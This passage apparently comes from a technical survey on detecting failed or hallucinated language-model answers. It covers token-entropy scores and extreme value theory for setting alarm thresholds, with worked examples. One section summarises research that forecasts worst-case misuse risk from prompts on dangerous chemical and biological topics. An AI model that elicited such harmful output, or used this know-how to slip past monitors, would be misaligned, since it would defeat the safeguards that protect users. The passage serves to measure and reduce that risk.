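Some of the difference may come from a token's position in a claim rather than from hallucination. A hallucinated passage tends to begin where a new claim begins, and many continuations are possible there even if the claim turns out to be true. The non-hallucinated tokens in the comparison include word endings and other tokens that are nearly certain. Comparing the first tokens of false claims with the first tokens of true ones would be fairer.

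*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) compares right and wrong predictions at the positions where models tend to make errors in multi-step problems. Wrong predictions had higher average entropy in all four models tested, across seven tasks with 100 samples each, so the type of position probably doesn't explain the whole rise in entropy.

### High peaks in sound reasoning

Wang and colleagues call the top fifth of tokens by entropy "forking tokens", because the model could continue in several directions from them. These include connectives and words that introduce an assumption or a definition, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". Tokens with the lowest entropy mostly finish a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression.

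Entropy depends on how many options the model has and how evenly it spreads probability over them, not on whether the choice affects the answer. An even choice between a right and a wrong number has entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. An even choice among 20 ways to begin a sentence has entropy of log 20, or 3.0 nats, even if all 20 lead to the same answer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether high entropy at forks is useful by changing the sampling temperature separately for forking tokens and for all others. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so raising it evens out the probabilities. On AIME problems, lowering the temperature at forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Moderately raising it at forks improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense. High entropy at a fork is therefore often part of good reasoning, and an alarm that treats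 it as a sign of failure will flag good solutions.

Comparing each token's entropy with that of the tokens before it doesn't remove the problem. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags a token if its entropy is more than four standard deviations above the mean of the previous 25 tokens. If those 25 entropies have a mean of 0.1 nats and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 0.9 nats. With two distilled reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, the tokens flagged most often were mainly function words and connectives, including "the", "so", "but", "that", "perhaps" and "if".

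"The" is common in any text, so its place on a list of counts means little. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) took the top 5% of tokens by entropy in each solution and found many instances of "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems". Unlike "the", these words express doubt, but a model can also write them while checking a correct answer.

Forks can still be good places to intervene. At each flagged token, Mu and colleagues adjust the model's hidden state to lower the entropy while keeping the earlier text likely. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 from 49.3% to 61.3%, averaged over five runs. Lowering the temperature at forks does harm, but it only makes the most likely token more likely, whereas changing the hidden state can put a different token first.

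Averaging entropy over a short window of tokens helps somewhat. *ARES* (2025) reports that single-token entropy often reflects punctuation and function words, and that window entropy identifies the tokens that matter for the reasoning with a higher F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall). It also reports that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where the argument changes direction. Entropy can therefore miss a turning point if the model is confident about taking it.

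### Early and late peaks

The position of the peak might help distinguish harmless forks from errors. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested this with a score that adds each token's entropy to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current and previous next-token distributions. The divergence measures how much the distribution has changed, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. On 300 GSM8K problems, the highest score in a solution predicted wrong answers from two small models with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.74. For one of the models, the divergence alone gave an AUROC of about 0.52, so the signal depended on entropy.

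In a separate run of 100 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter model, later peaks went with lower accuracy.

| Position of the peak | Solutions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the text | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has time to recover from early instability but not from late instability. The order was the same when they looked for the peak only in a fixed stretch at the start, so a lack of remaining text can't be the whole explanation. The sample is small, with only 14 late-peak solutions, two of which were correct.

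These results are compatible with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that most failures begin early, because most solutions peak early whether or not they succeed. By the percentages in the table, 31 of the 62 wrong solutions also peaked in the first quarter, so an alarm that ignored early peaks would miss half of the failures. The labels cover only final answers, so the distance between the peak and the error is unknown. The controller of Ding and colleagues allows for some distance by searching for a place to cut just before the peak.

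### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, ask how much of a solution one needs to see to predict that it will fail. In what they call committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the beginning of the text predicts failure better than the whole. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and the whole text predicts failure best. They distinguish the two as follows:

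1. Generate one solution per question and compute five uncertainty scores at each token, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens.
2. Take the mean and the maximum of each score over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the whole solution.
3. For each length, train a logistic regression to predict failure from these ten numbers, and test it on questions left out of the training.
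4. Compare the lengths by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate.

If a short prefix predicts failure better than the whole solution, the commitment point is where that prefix ends. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, which could make the full text look more informative than it is. The researchers therefore removed everything after the final answer.

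Later tokens can weaken detection. They dilute an early rise in the mean, and they make a sound solution more likely to contain a high fork too, so an early peak that set a failed solution apart may no longer do so by the end.

Of 23 model-dataset configurations covering mathematics, science and coding, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. The predicted direction held in all 14 committed cases and six of the nine persistent ones, for a total of 20. The three exceptions were within 0.003 of no difference. The 23 include one configuration split by difficulty. Without the split, the predicted direction held in 17 of 20.

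This is weaker support than it seems, because a configuration counts as committed only if some prefix did better than the full text, so all 14 were bound to go in the predicted direction. Choosing the best of up to six prefixes also makes it more likely that one wins by chance. Across the committed configurations, the prefix's pooled advantage was only 0.013 in PR-AUC (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020). Only a few configurations, such as Gemma4-31B on coding problems, had a clear advantage individually.

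The commitment point is also defined for a model and a dataset, so it doesn't show where the error is in any particular solution. It could still help an operator decide how many tokens to examine.

Other work has found something like persistent uncertainty. *ERR+* (2026) reports that the running mean of entropy falls after an initial exploratory phase in correct solutions, but falls less sharply in incorrect ones. *EDIS* describes wrong solutions in which entropy drops and then rebounds. In such cases, uncertainty returns throughout the text, so the position of the highest-entropy token is weak evidence of where the error began.

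### Wrong answers with low entropy

Some wrong answers have no unusual entropy anywhere, or at least none that shows up in the average. In *Think Just Enough* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B's mean entropy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.242 for correct answers and 0.255 for incorrect ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.23). On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, Chen and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have higher peaks. They attribute this to confident errors, although correct answers were very rare in that experiment.

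Generating several answers can help when a single one gives no warning. Thoria and colleagues compared token scores with agreement among 15 answers to each GPQA question. Across three models, the PR-AUC was about 0.42 for token scores and 0.78 for agreement. Combining the two raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045 over agreement alone. But agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time, which committed failure can cause.

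The relation between entropy and error can change with the harness, the program that calls the model, runs its tools and feeds the results back to it. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents that use the same model with different harnesses. For Gemma-4-31B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, they plotted each attempt's mean entropy against its length.

| Software | Mean entropy of wrong attempts |
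|---|---|
| None (a single response without tools) | low, with many long attempts |
| OpenCode | low, with many long attempts |
| OpenClaw | similar to correct attempts |
| ZeroClaw | higher than in correct attempts |

A threshold chosen with ZeroClaw could therefore miss most failures with OpenCode. Long attempts with low entropy may include repetition loops, where the model is nearly certain of every token. In other tests, entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. The model probably becomes more certain because it has concrete text to work from, even if that text doesn't help.

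These are mean entropies, so the peaks might show a different pattern. Zhou and colleagues also calculated entropy from only the most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, which can lower the value considerably. In the earlier four-city example, keeping only Canberra and Sydney would reduce the entropy from 0.85 to 0.53 nats. Some commercial models provide only their top 20 probabilities, so their entropies have the same limitation.

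### Three constructed traces

Three invented solutions to one problem show how the summaries respond to these cases. A train travels 180 km in 2 hours 15 minutes, and the model has to find its average speed. The correct answer is 180 / 2.25 = 80 km/h. Each solution is 200 tokens long. Every fifth token is a mild fork with an entropy of 0.8 nats, and the others are at 0.02. The mean is 0.176, about the same as Ding and colleagues measured in correct answers. The solutions differ from this background as follows:

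- In the first, the model spreads its probability over several ways of writing the time, in minutes, fractions or decimals. Five consecutive tokens have entropies of 1.5, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.1. The model writes 2.15 hours and gets 83.7 km/h, which is wrong.
- In the second, about 20 words are equally likely at the start of a sentence, which raises one of the mild forks to 3.0 nats. The model converts the time correctly and gets 80 km/h.
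- In the third, the model writes 2.15 hours with almost complete certainty. No token departs from the background, and the answer is again 83.7 km/h.

| Solution | Answer | Mean | Peak | Worst five-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike at the error | wrong | 0.212 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| Spike at a harmless fork | right | 0.187 | 3.0 | 0.62 |
| Confident error | wrong | 0.176 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Spike at the error, then 1,800 more tokens | wrong | 0.180 | 2.0 | 1.60 |

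As in the earlier comparison of window lengths, the peak ranks the harmless fork as worse than the error, while a short window ranks them correctly. The mean also ranks them correctly, but by a small margin. If the model continues at the background level for another 1,800 tokens after the error, as the long failed solutions of Zhu and colleagues suggest it might, the mean for the solution with the error falls below the mean for the correct one.

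The confident error has the lowest value on every measure. It scores the same as a correct solution with no unusual fork, so no threshold could separate the two. The negative log-likelihood would be low too. Generating more solutions might reveal the error if some used 2.25, and a trained probe might catch it.

The window works well here partly because the harmless fork is a single token. If the model had gone through the same five uncertain tokens while converting the time but had written 2.25, the entropies could be the same as in the first solution, even though the answer would be right. Entropy measures the spread of options before the model picks one, so even a window in the right place can't show whether the model picked correctly.

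## Block maxima and why longer answers have higher peaks

A longer answer tends to have a higher peak score even if nothing is wrong with it, because every extra token is another chance of a high score. An alarm with a fixed peak threshold will therefore flag long answers too often. Extreme value theory describes how quickly the peak rises with length, so it can help compare each answer with sound answers of the same length.

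### How the peak grows

Assume for now that the token scores in a sound answer are independent draws from one distribution, and let F(x) be the probability that a score is at most x. The peak of n tokens is at most x only if every one of the n scores is, so

P(peak ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

If a sound token exceeds the alarm level with probability 0.0001, F(x) is 0.9999 and the chance of a false alarm in an answer of n tokens is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. The last column below shows how much the mean varies by chance when token scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 nats.

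| Tokens in the answer | Chance that the peak trips the alarm | Standard deviation of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 0.042 |
| 2,000 | 18% | 0.013 |
| 20,000 | 86% | 0.004 |

To keep false alarms at 1%, the operator would need a level that sound tokens exceed about once in 20,000 for the shortest of these answers and once in 2 million for the longest. High scores tend to cluster in real text, so these false-alarm rates are somewhat too high, but the peak still rises with length.

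The mean, unlike the maximum, stabilizes with length. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version of this that doesn't assume independent tokens. As a generated text gets longer, its average negative log-likelihood converges to the average entropy of the distributions the model drew from. The proof only requires that the non-zero token probabilities stay above some minimum. The result allows long answers to differ in mean entropy, so the mean can still separate an answer that is uncertain throughout from one that isn't.

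How fast the peak rises with length depends on the tail of the token scores. In an exponential tail with scale β, the chance of exceeding a high level x is proportional to exp(−x/β). The level that one token in n exceeds is then β log n plus a constant, so an answer ten times as long has a peak about β log 10, or 2.3β, higher. If β is 0.3 nats, that is 0.69 nats. The gap between wrong and right answers in the data of Ding and colleagues was 0.64 nats, so a large enough difference in length could produce a gap of that size on its own.

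Other tails give quite different growth. The table shows the median peak of n independent scores.

| Distribution of token scores | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.997 | 0.9997 | 0.99997 |
| Standard normal | 2.70 | 3.39 | 3.98 |
| Exponential with scale 1 | 5.67 | 7.97 | 10.27 |
| Pareto, with P(score > x) = 1/x² | 17 | 54 | 170 |

### The generalized extreme value distribution

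As n grows, the distribution of the peak keeps moving upwards or piles up at an upper limit, so it has no useful limiting shape unless one shifts and rescales it. For exponential scores with scale 1, subtracting log n is enough:

P(peak − log n ≤ x) = (1 − exp(−x)/n)ⁿ → exp(−exp(−x))

This limit is the Gumbel distribution. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which MathWorld's *Extreme Value Theory* sets out, covers the general case. If some choice of shift and scale gives a limit that isn't concentrated at a single point, the limit belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family:

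G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The formula applies where the expression in square brackets is positive. The location μ shifts the curve, the scale σ stretches it, and the tail index ξ sets its shape. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}.

| Type | Tail index | Which token scores lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | scores with roughly exponential or thinner tails, such as the exponential and the normal |
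| Fréchet | ξ > 0 | scores with power-law tails, such as the Pareto |
| Weibull | ξ < 0 | scores that approach a finite upper limit as a power law, such as the uniform |

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the limiting distribution of maxima, as the central limit theorem does for averages, but it allows three types of limit instead of one. It doesn't guarantee that a limit exists or give the answer length needed for a good approximation. Token entropy has a ceiling, which in principle rules out the Fréchet type, but the entropies in an answer of a few thousand tokens may never come close enough to that ceiling for it to affect the fit.

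A fitted GEV gives return levels. The N-block return level is the value that a block maximum exceeds with probability 1/N, so it solves G(x) = 1 − 1/N:

x = μ + (σ/ξ){[−log(1 − 1/N)]^(−ξ) − 1}

For ξ = 0, the N-block return level is μ − σ log[−log(1 − 1/N)]. If each block is one sound answer, an operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of sound answers would set the threshold at the 100-answer return level.

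Suppose the peak entropies of sound answers of equal length follow a GEV with μ = 3.1 and σ = 0.3 nats.

| Tail index | Exceeded once in 100 answers | Exceeded once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.00 | 4.36 |
| 0 | 4.48 | 5.86 |
| 0.2 | 5.36 | 11.06 |

The values in the right-hand column are extrapolated from 1,000 sound answers, and they depend heavily on a tail index that the data may not determine precisely.

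### What to use as a block

Treating each answer as one block gives the operator the false alarm rate per answer, which is the rate that matters. But the theorem describes the maximum of a fixed number of scores, and answers vary in length.

An operator can avoid this length effect by cutting every answer into fixed windows of, say, 500 tokens and recording the highest score in each. A 20,000-token answer would then give 40 maxima, but they share a prompt and a topic, so they contain less information than 40 maxima from different answers. Each window is also another chance for a false alarm, so keeping the rate for the whole answer at 1% requires a rate of about 0.025% per window. Answers shorter than the window don't fill even one block.

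A sliding window that moves one token at a time produces many more maxima but hardly any new information, because one token with a high value can be the maximum of 500 consecutive windows. The largest of these maxima is the peak of the whole answer. Sliding windows are more useful for averages, as in Fu and colleagues' worst-window score. That score is also a maximum, taken over many overlapping averages, so it too tends to get worse as answers get longer.

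A block can also be a unit of content, such as a single factual claim. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) splits long answers into such claims and includes two token-based baselines for each: the highest entropy among its tokens and their perplexity (the exponential of their average negative log-likelihood). On biographies, the highest entropy did slightly better than perplexity for all five models with available token probabilities. Both did much worse than checking whether other sampled answers supported the claim. Claims are short and fairly similar in length, so length affects the peak less than it does in whole answers.

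### Answers of random length

If answer length N varies but doesn't affect the distribution of the token scores, the chance that the peak is at most x is the average of F(x)ᴺ over the lengths. This average generally isn't a GEV distribution, even if the peaks at each fixed length follow one.

For example, suppose the peaks at a fixed length follow the Gumbel distribution and the lengths follow an exponential distribution. Averaging over length then gives the logistic distribution, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), in standard units. Its 99th percentile is 4.595, almost the same as the Gumbel's 4.600, but its 10th percentile is −2.20, compared with −0.83 for the Gumbel. Random length therefore distorts the body of the distribution much more than the upper tail, if the average length is finite. This makes fitting harder because the body mostly determines the shape of a GEV fitted to the peaks of all answers.

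Even if the overall false-alarm rate is right, long answers get most of the false alarms. Suppose half of all sound answers have 200 tokens and half have 20,000, and each token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold. The false-alarm rate is then 1% overall, but 0.02% for the short answers and 1.98% for the long ones.

Villani and colleagues assume that the token entropies of a sound answer are independent draws from a single distribution that doesn't depend on the answer's length. They acknowledge that independence doesn't strictly hold. The assumption about length is also doubtful, since hard problems probably produce answers that are both longer and more uncertain.

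### Why the peak term of the Calibrated Entropy Score saturates

In the Calibrated Entropy Score, the peak's percentile among single tokens from sound answers, F₀(peak), is close to 100% for nearly every long answer.

Under independence, F₀(peak) is at most u with probability uⁿ. Its median is therefore 2^(−1/n), which is 0.9993 for 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens in a sound answer | 5th percentile of F₀(peak) | Median | 95th percentile |
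|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.933 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9993 | 0.99995 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.99993 | 0.999995 |

In a 1,000-token answer, moving the peak from the 5th to the 95th percentile of peaks in sound answers raises the combined score by about 0.15%, while moving the mean from just the 70th to the 71st percentile of F₀ raises it by 0.7%. Even a peak higher than any sound token would add only 0.035% relative to the median sound answer. The peak term can vary more in answers of about ten tokens, and the combined score slightly outperformed mean entropy on answers of about that length.

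The theoretical guarantee has a related weakness. Villani and colleagues prove that false positives become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, but the proof sets the peak's factor to 1 and relies only on the mean. They also prove that detection eventually becomes certain, but only if hallucinated answers can reach entropies that no sound token reaches.

### A length-adjusted peak

The remedy is to compare each peak with other peaks from sound answers of the same length:

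adjusted peak = F₀(peak)ⁿ

If the scores are independent, this number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for sound answers of any length, so an alarm that flags values above 0.99 would have a 1% false-alarm rate.

When the peak is high, the adjusted peak is close to exp(−m), where m = n[1 − F₀(peak)] is the expected number of tokens above that level in a sound answer. If sound token scores are exponentially distributed with scale 1, a 200-token answer with a peak of 8 has m = 0.067 and an adjusted peak of 0.94, while a 20,000-token answer with a peak of 10 has m = 0.91 and an adjusted peak of 0.40. The longer answer's peak is higher but less unusual for its length.

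F₀ is hard to estimate far enough into the tail. For a 20,000-token answer, an adjusted peak of 0.99 corresponds to a level that one sound token in 2 million exceeds. Estimating that rate by counting would require many millions of sound tokens, and raising F₀ to the power 20,000 magnifies small errors in it. Dependence between tokens also makes the effective number of independent chances smaller than n.

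Another way to adjust for length is to fit a GEV distribution G to the peaks themselves. The maximum over k independent blocks then has distribution G(x)ᵏ, which is a GEV with the same tail index ξ, scale σk^ξ, and location μ + σ(k^ξ − 1)/ξ.

If ξ = 0, the scale stays the same and the location rises by σ log k. An operator could therefore fit the curve to answers of about 2,000 tokens and shift it for answers of 5,000.

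Regression is simpler still. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line that predicts an uncertainty score from answer length, and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. It wasn't designed for peaks, but it could be adapted by fitting the line to sound answers only and using the logarithm of length, since an exponential tail makes the peak rise linearly with log n. If ξ isn't zero, the spread of the peaks also changes with length, so subtracting a line won't give every length the same false-alarm rate.

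Any of these adjustments can lower the AUROC because they reduce the effect of length. In mathematics, wrong answers tend to be longer, so some of the raw peak's predictive power comes from length. An operator who wants that information can add length as a separate input and see how much it contributes.

### How length distorts tests of uncertainty measures

Vashurin and colleagues found that dividing an uncertainty score by answer length doesn't remove the effect of length. They tested three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on translation, and two of them also on summarization and grade-school mathematics. The total negative log-likelihood of an answer rose with length, as expected of a sum, while perplexity and mean entropy mostly fell. The mean over a long answer may vary little by chance, but it can still change systematically with length.

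On the mathematics problems, longer answers were more often wrong, yet they tended to have lower mean entropy. Vashurin and colleagues removed the length trend from the uncertainty score and added back the trend in accuracy, which they estimated from labelled examples. They measured how much average quality rises when the most uncertain answers are rejected, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. On mathematics, the correction raised this result by 0.08 for mean entropy and 0.09 for perplexity, but on summarization it raised both by only 0.01.

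The labels can also be biased by length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labelling errors skew AUROC systematically if they are correlated with the uncertainty score. Random errors only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5.

Suppose, for example, that half of the answers are long and that 30% of answers are wrong at either length. Length then has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting errors. If the labelling method also marks a fifth of the correct long answers as wrong, that AUROC rises to 0.575, although long answers are still no more likely to be wrong. Because the peak score rises with length, the same labelling mistake would raise its AUROC too.

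Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven ways of labelling answers for correctness, on four question-answering datasets and four models. Common labelling methods count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and some of these penalize a correct answer for being long. Under such methods, answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty measure. When a language model judged correctness instead, length ranked last. The language-model judges also agreed most closely with human annotators, who labelled 450 answers.

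Exact grading of mathematics answers avoids this labelling bias. But if length and error really are associated, the peak can still look more informative than it is. A fair test would compare the peak with length alone, or compare answers of similar length.

### Taking the maximum over prompts

Jones and colleagues apply the theory to prompts instead of tokens. They use a small evaluation set to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among n prompts in deployment, where p is the probability that a given prompt elicits the bad behaviour.

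They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. They assume that ψ has a Gumbel-type tail, so that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest evaluation scores and extend the line. Under this assumption, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻¹², and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 10⁻⁵·³ for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻³·⁶ for one in 100,000.

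Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel-type tail partly by analogy. When developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation. They suggest that drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is a similar kind of optimization. The theorem also allows two other types of tail, and their method doesn't test for them.

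The main misuse experiment used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics and measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. For four models, it used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

| Experiment | Average error, straight-line tail | Average error, normal distribution fitted to all scores |
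|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful sentence | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Misaligned multiple-choice answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Errors are measured in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.67 means a factor of about 47. Forecasts of the harmful sentence were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.67 and 72% figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error, which averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 prompts.

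When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, errors were much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude. But they took 100 to 500 samples per prompt, so they couldn't measure non-zero probabilities below 1 in 500, which left less room for large errors on this scale. No experiment extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Going from an evaluation set to billions of real requests would take a much larger extrapolation, and the experiments don't cover changes in the kinds of prompts users send.

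A later test was less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the evaluation set.

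Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three main causes:

- The true rarity of the highest evaluation scores is uncertain. With ten points and the usual way of assigning ranks, this noise makes the forecast too high on average. That fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose misuse forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.
- The tail may be curved. A tail heavier than exponential makes the forecast too low, and a lighter one makes it too high.
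- The evaluation set may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. The forecast then describes only the common kinds and can be far too low.

No choice of curve can make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the data. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that its highest risks become easier to forecast. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Token scores have the same weakness, because if all the sound answers used for calibration are English prose, they provide little information about peaks in code.

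In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address a different limitation, that the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. They sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweight the answers by how likely the original model was to write them. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

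They then estimate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, the same formula as for independent tokens. On 7,725 paraphrased prompts, estimates from 30% of the data closely matched results on the other 70%, which stood in for deployment. This test is fairly easy because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large, and because randomly splitting 25 paraphrases per question puts versions of nearly every question in both sets.

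### Fitting the curve to response lengths

A GEV can also fit data that aren't maxima. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, fitted one to the word counts of 14,301 GPT-4o answers to factual questions. With ordinary prompts at a temperature of 0.7, the GEV fitted better than the log-normal and Weibull distributions, with an R² of 0.998 between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions.

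They interpret the fitted shape parameter, −0.41, as a sign that answer length has an upper limit. But they used SciPy, whose shape parameter c has the opposite sign to the tail index ξ. So ξ is +0.41, which means a heavy tail with no upper limit. If ξ were −0.41, the maximum would be about 61 words, but the longest answer had 680 and 5% of answers exceeded 109. A GEV with ξ = +0.41 and the same location and scale has its 95th percentile at 109 words, which matches the data.

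The more basic problem is that each word count is a single observation, not the highest value in a block. The theorem gives a reason to expect a GEV only for maxima. For other data, the GEV is a flexible three-parameter curve, and a close fit to the bulk of the data is no reason to trust it beyond the longest answer observed.

Jiao and colleagues also fitted hybrid curves, which switch to a generalized Pareto distribution above a high percentile. All three curves have an excellent R² but imply quite different extremes.

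| Curve | R² | Tail index | Implied length exceeded once in 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEV throughout | 0.998 | 0.41 | about 3,900 words |
| Generalized Pareto above the 95th percentile | 0.9993 | 0.36 | about 3,000 words |
| Generalized Pareto above the 97th percentile | 0.9995 | 0.18 | about 1,500 words |

The tail index in the last row is low partly because Jiao and colleagues chose the threshold with a criterion that penalized large values of ξ. R² is a poor guide here because it mostly measures the fit to ordinary answers. Theory supports the generalized Pareto curves above a high enough threshold, even though the data aren't block maxima. But the gap between the two curves' estimates shows how much the result depends on where the tail begins.

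## Exceedances over a threshold and the generalized Pareto distribution

The block maxima method keeps only the highest score from each answer, so it discards a second high score even if that score would have been the maximum in most other answers. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every score above a high threshold and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these scores exceed it. An operator can then calculate the alarm level that sound tokens exceed at a chosen rate. When that rate is very low, the alarm level, like a return level, depends mostly on the fitted tail index.

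### The limiting distribution of excesses

Let u be the threshold and call X − u the excess of a score X above it. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes the excesses as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution. If block maxima have a GEV limit with tail index ξ, the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with the same ξ:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

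The formula applies when y and the expression in brackets are both positive. At ξ = 0, it becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u − σ/ξ. The converse of the theorem also holds, and *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) presents the two limits as equivalent conditions. Both methods therefore make the same assumption about the tail.

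The GPD follows from the GEV in two steps. For a block of n independent scores, F(x)ⁿ ≈ G(x), so the expected number of scores above a high level x is

n[1 − F(x)] ≈ −log G(x) = [1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)

where μ and s are the location and scale of the GEV. Dividing the value at u + y by the value at u removes n and leaves the GPD, with scale σ = s + ξ(u − μ). The scale therefore depends on the threshold, but the tail index doesn't.

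For three of the distributions in the earlier table of peaks, the GPD is exact at any threshold within their range.

| Token scores | Excesses over u | ξ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | uniform between 0 and 1 − u | −1 | 1 − u |
| Exponential with scale 1 | exponential with scale 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pareto, with P(score > x) = 1/x² | P(excess > y) = (1 + y/u)⁻² | 0.5 | u/2 |

For most other distributions, including the normal, it is only an approximation that improves as the threshold rises.

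Keeping every exceedance uses more of the data than the block maxima method does. If 0.5% of tokens exceed the threshold, a 200-token block has one exceedance on average. The number per block is roughly Poisson if the scores are independent, as MathWorld explains for high levels in general. About 37% of blocks then have no exceedance, and their maximum is a fairly ordinary score. Another 26% have two or more, and the block maxima method keeps only the largest. It therefore discards about 37% of all exceedances, or about 90% with 2,000-token blocks.

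### From scores to an alarm level

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect token scores from sound answers and choose a threshold u.
2. Record the share p of scores above u, and the excess of each one.
3. Fit ξ and σ to the excesses.
4. Check the fitted curve against the data.
5. Calculate the level that a sound token passes with the target probability q.

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. For N excesses y₁ to y_N, this means maximizing

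−N log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

With Grimshaw's method, software only has to search over the ratio x = ξ/σ, because the best ξ for each x is the average of log(1 + xyᵢ).

A simple way to check the fit is a quantile plot, which plots the sorted excesses against the values the fitted distribution predicts. If the fit is good, the points should lie near a straight line. The Anderson–Darling test formally measures the mismatch between the data and the fitted distribution, with extra weight on the tails. An operator can also count how many scores from new, sound answers exceed a moderately high level estimated from the fit.

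Exceedance counts also help test whether observations are independent. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which uses a GPD to detect hardware errors in matrix multiplication, counted how many of the 4,096 rows in each multiplication exceeded the 99th percentile. The variance of these counts was 39.93, compared with the 40.55 expected for independent rows. Token scores would probably deviate more from independence, because high scores cluster within answers.

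The last step solves p[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) = q for the level x:

x = u + (σ/ξ)[(p/q)^ξ − 1]

For ξ = 0, the level is u + σ log(p/q).

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the threshold is 3 nats, 0.5% of sound tokens exceed it, and the fitted scale is 0.4 nats. For the level that one in 100,000 sound tokens exceeds, p/q is 0.005/0.00001 = 500. With ξ = 0, that level is 3 + 0.4 × log 500, or 5.49 nats. With ξ = 0.1, it is 3 + 4 × (500^0.1 − 1), or 6.45 nats.

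| Tail index | Passed once in 2,000 tokens | Once in 100,000 | Once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.82 | 4.85 | 5.64 |
| 0 | 3.92 | 5.49 | 7.33 |
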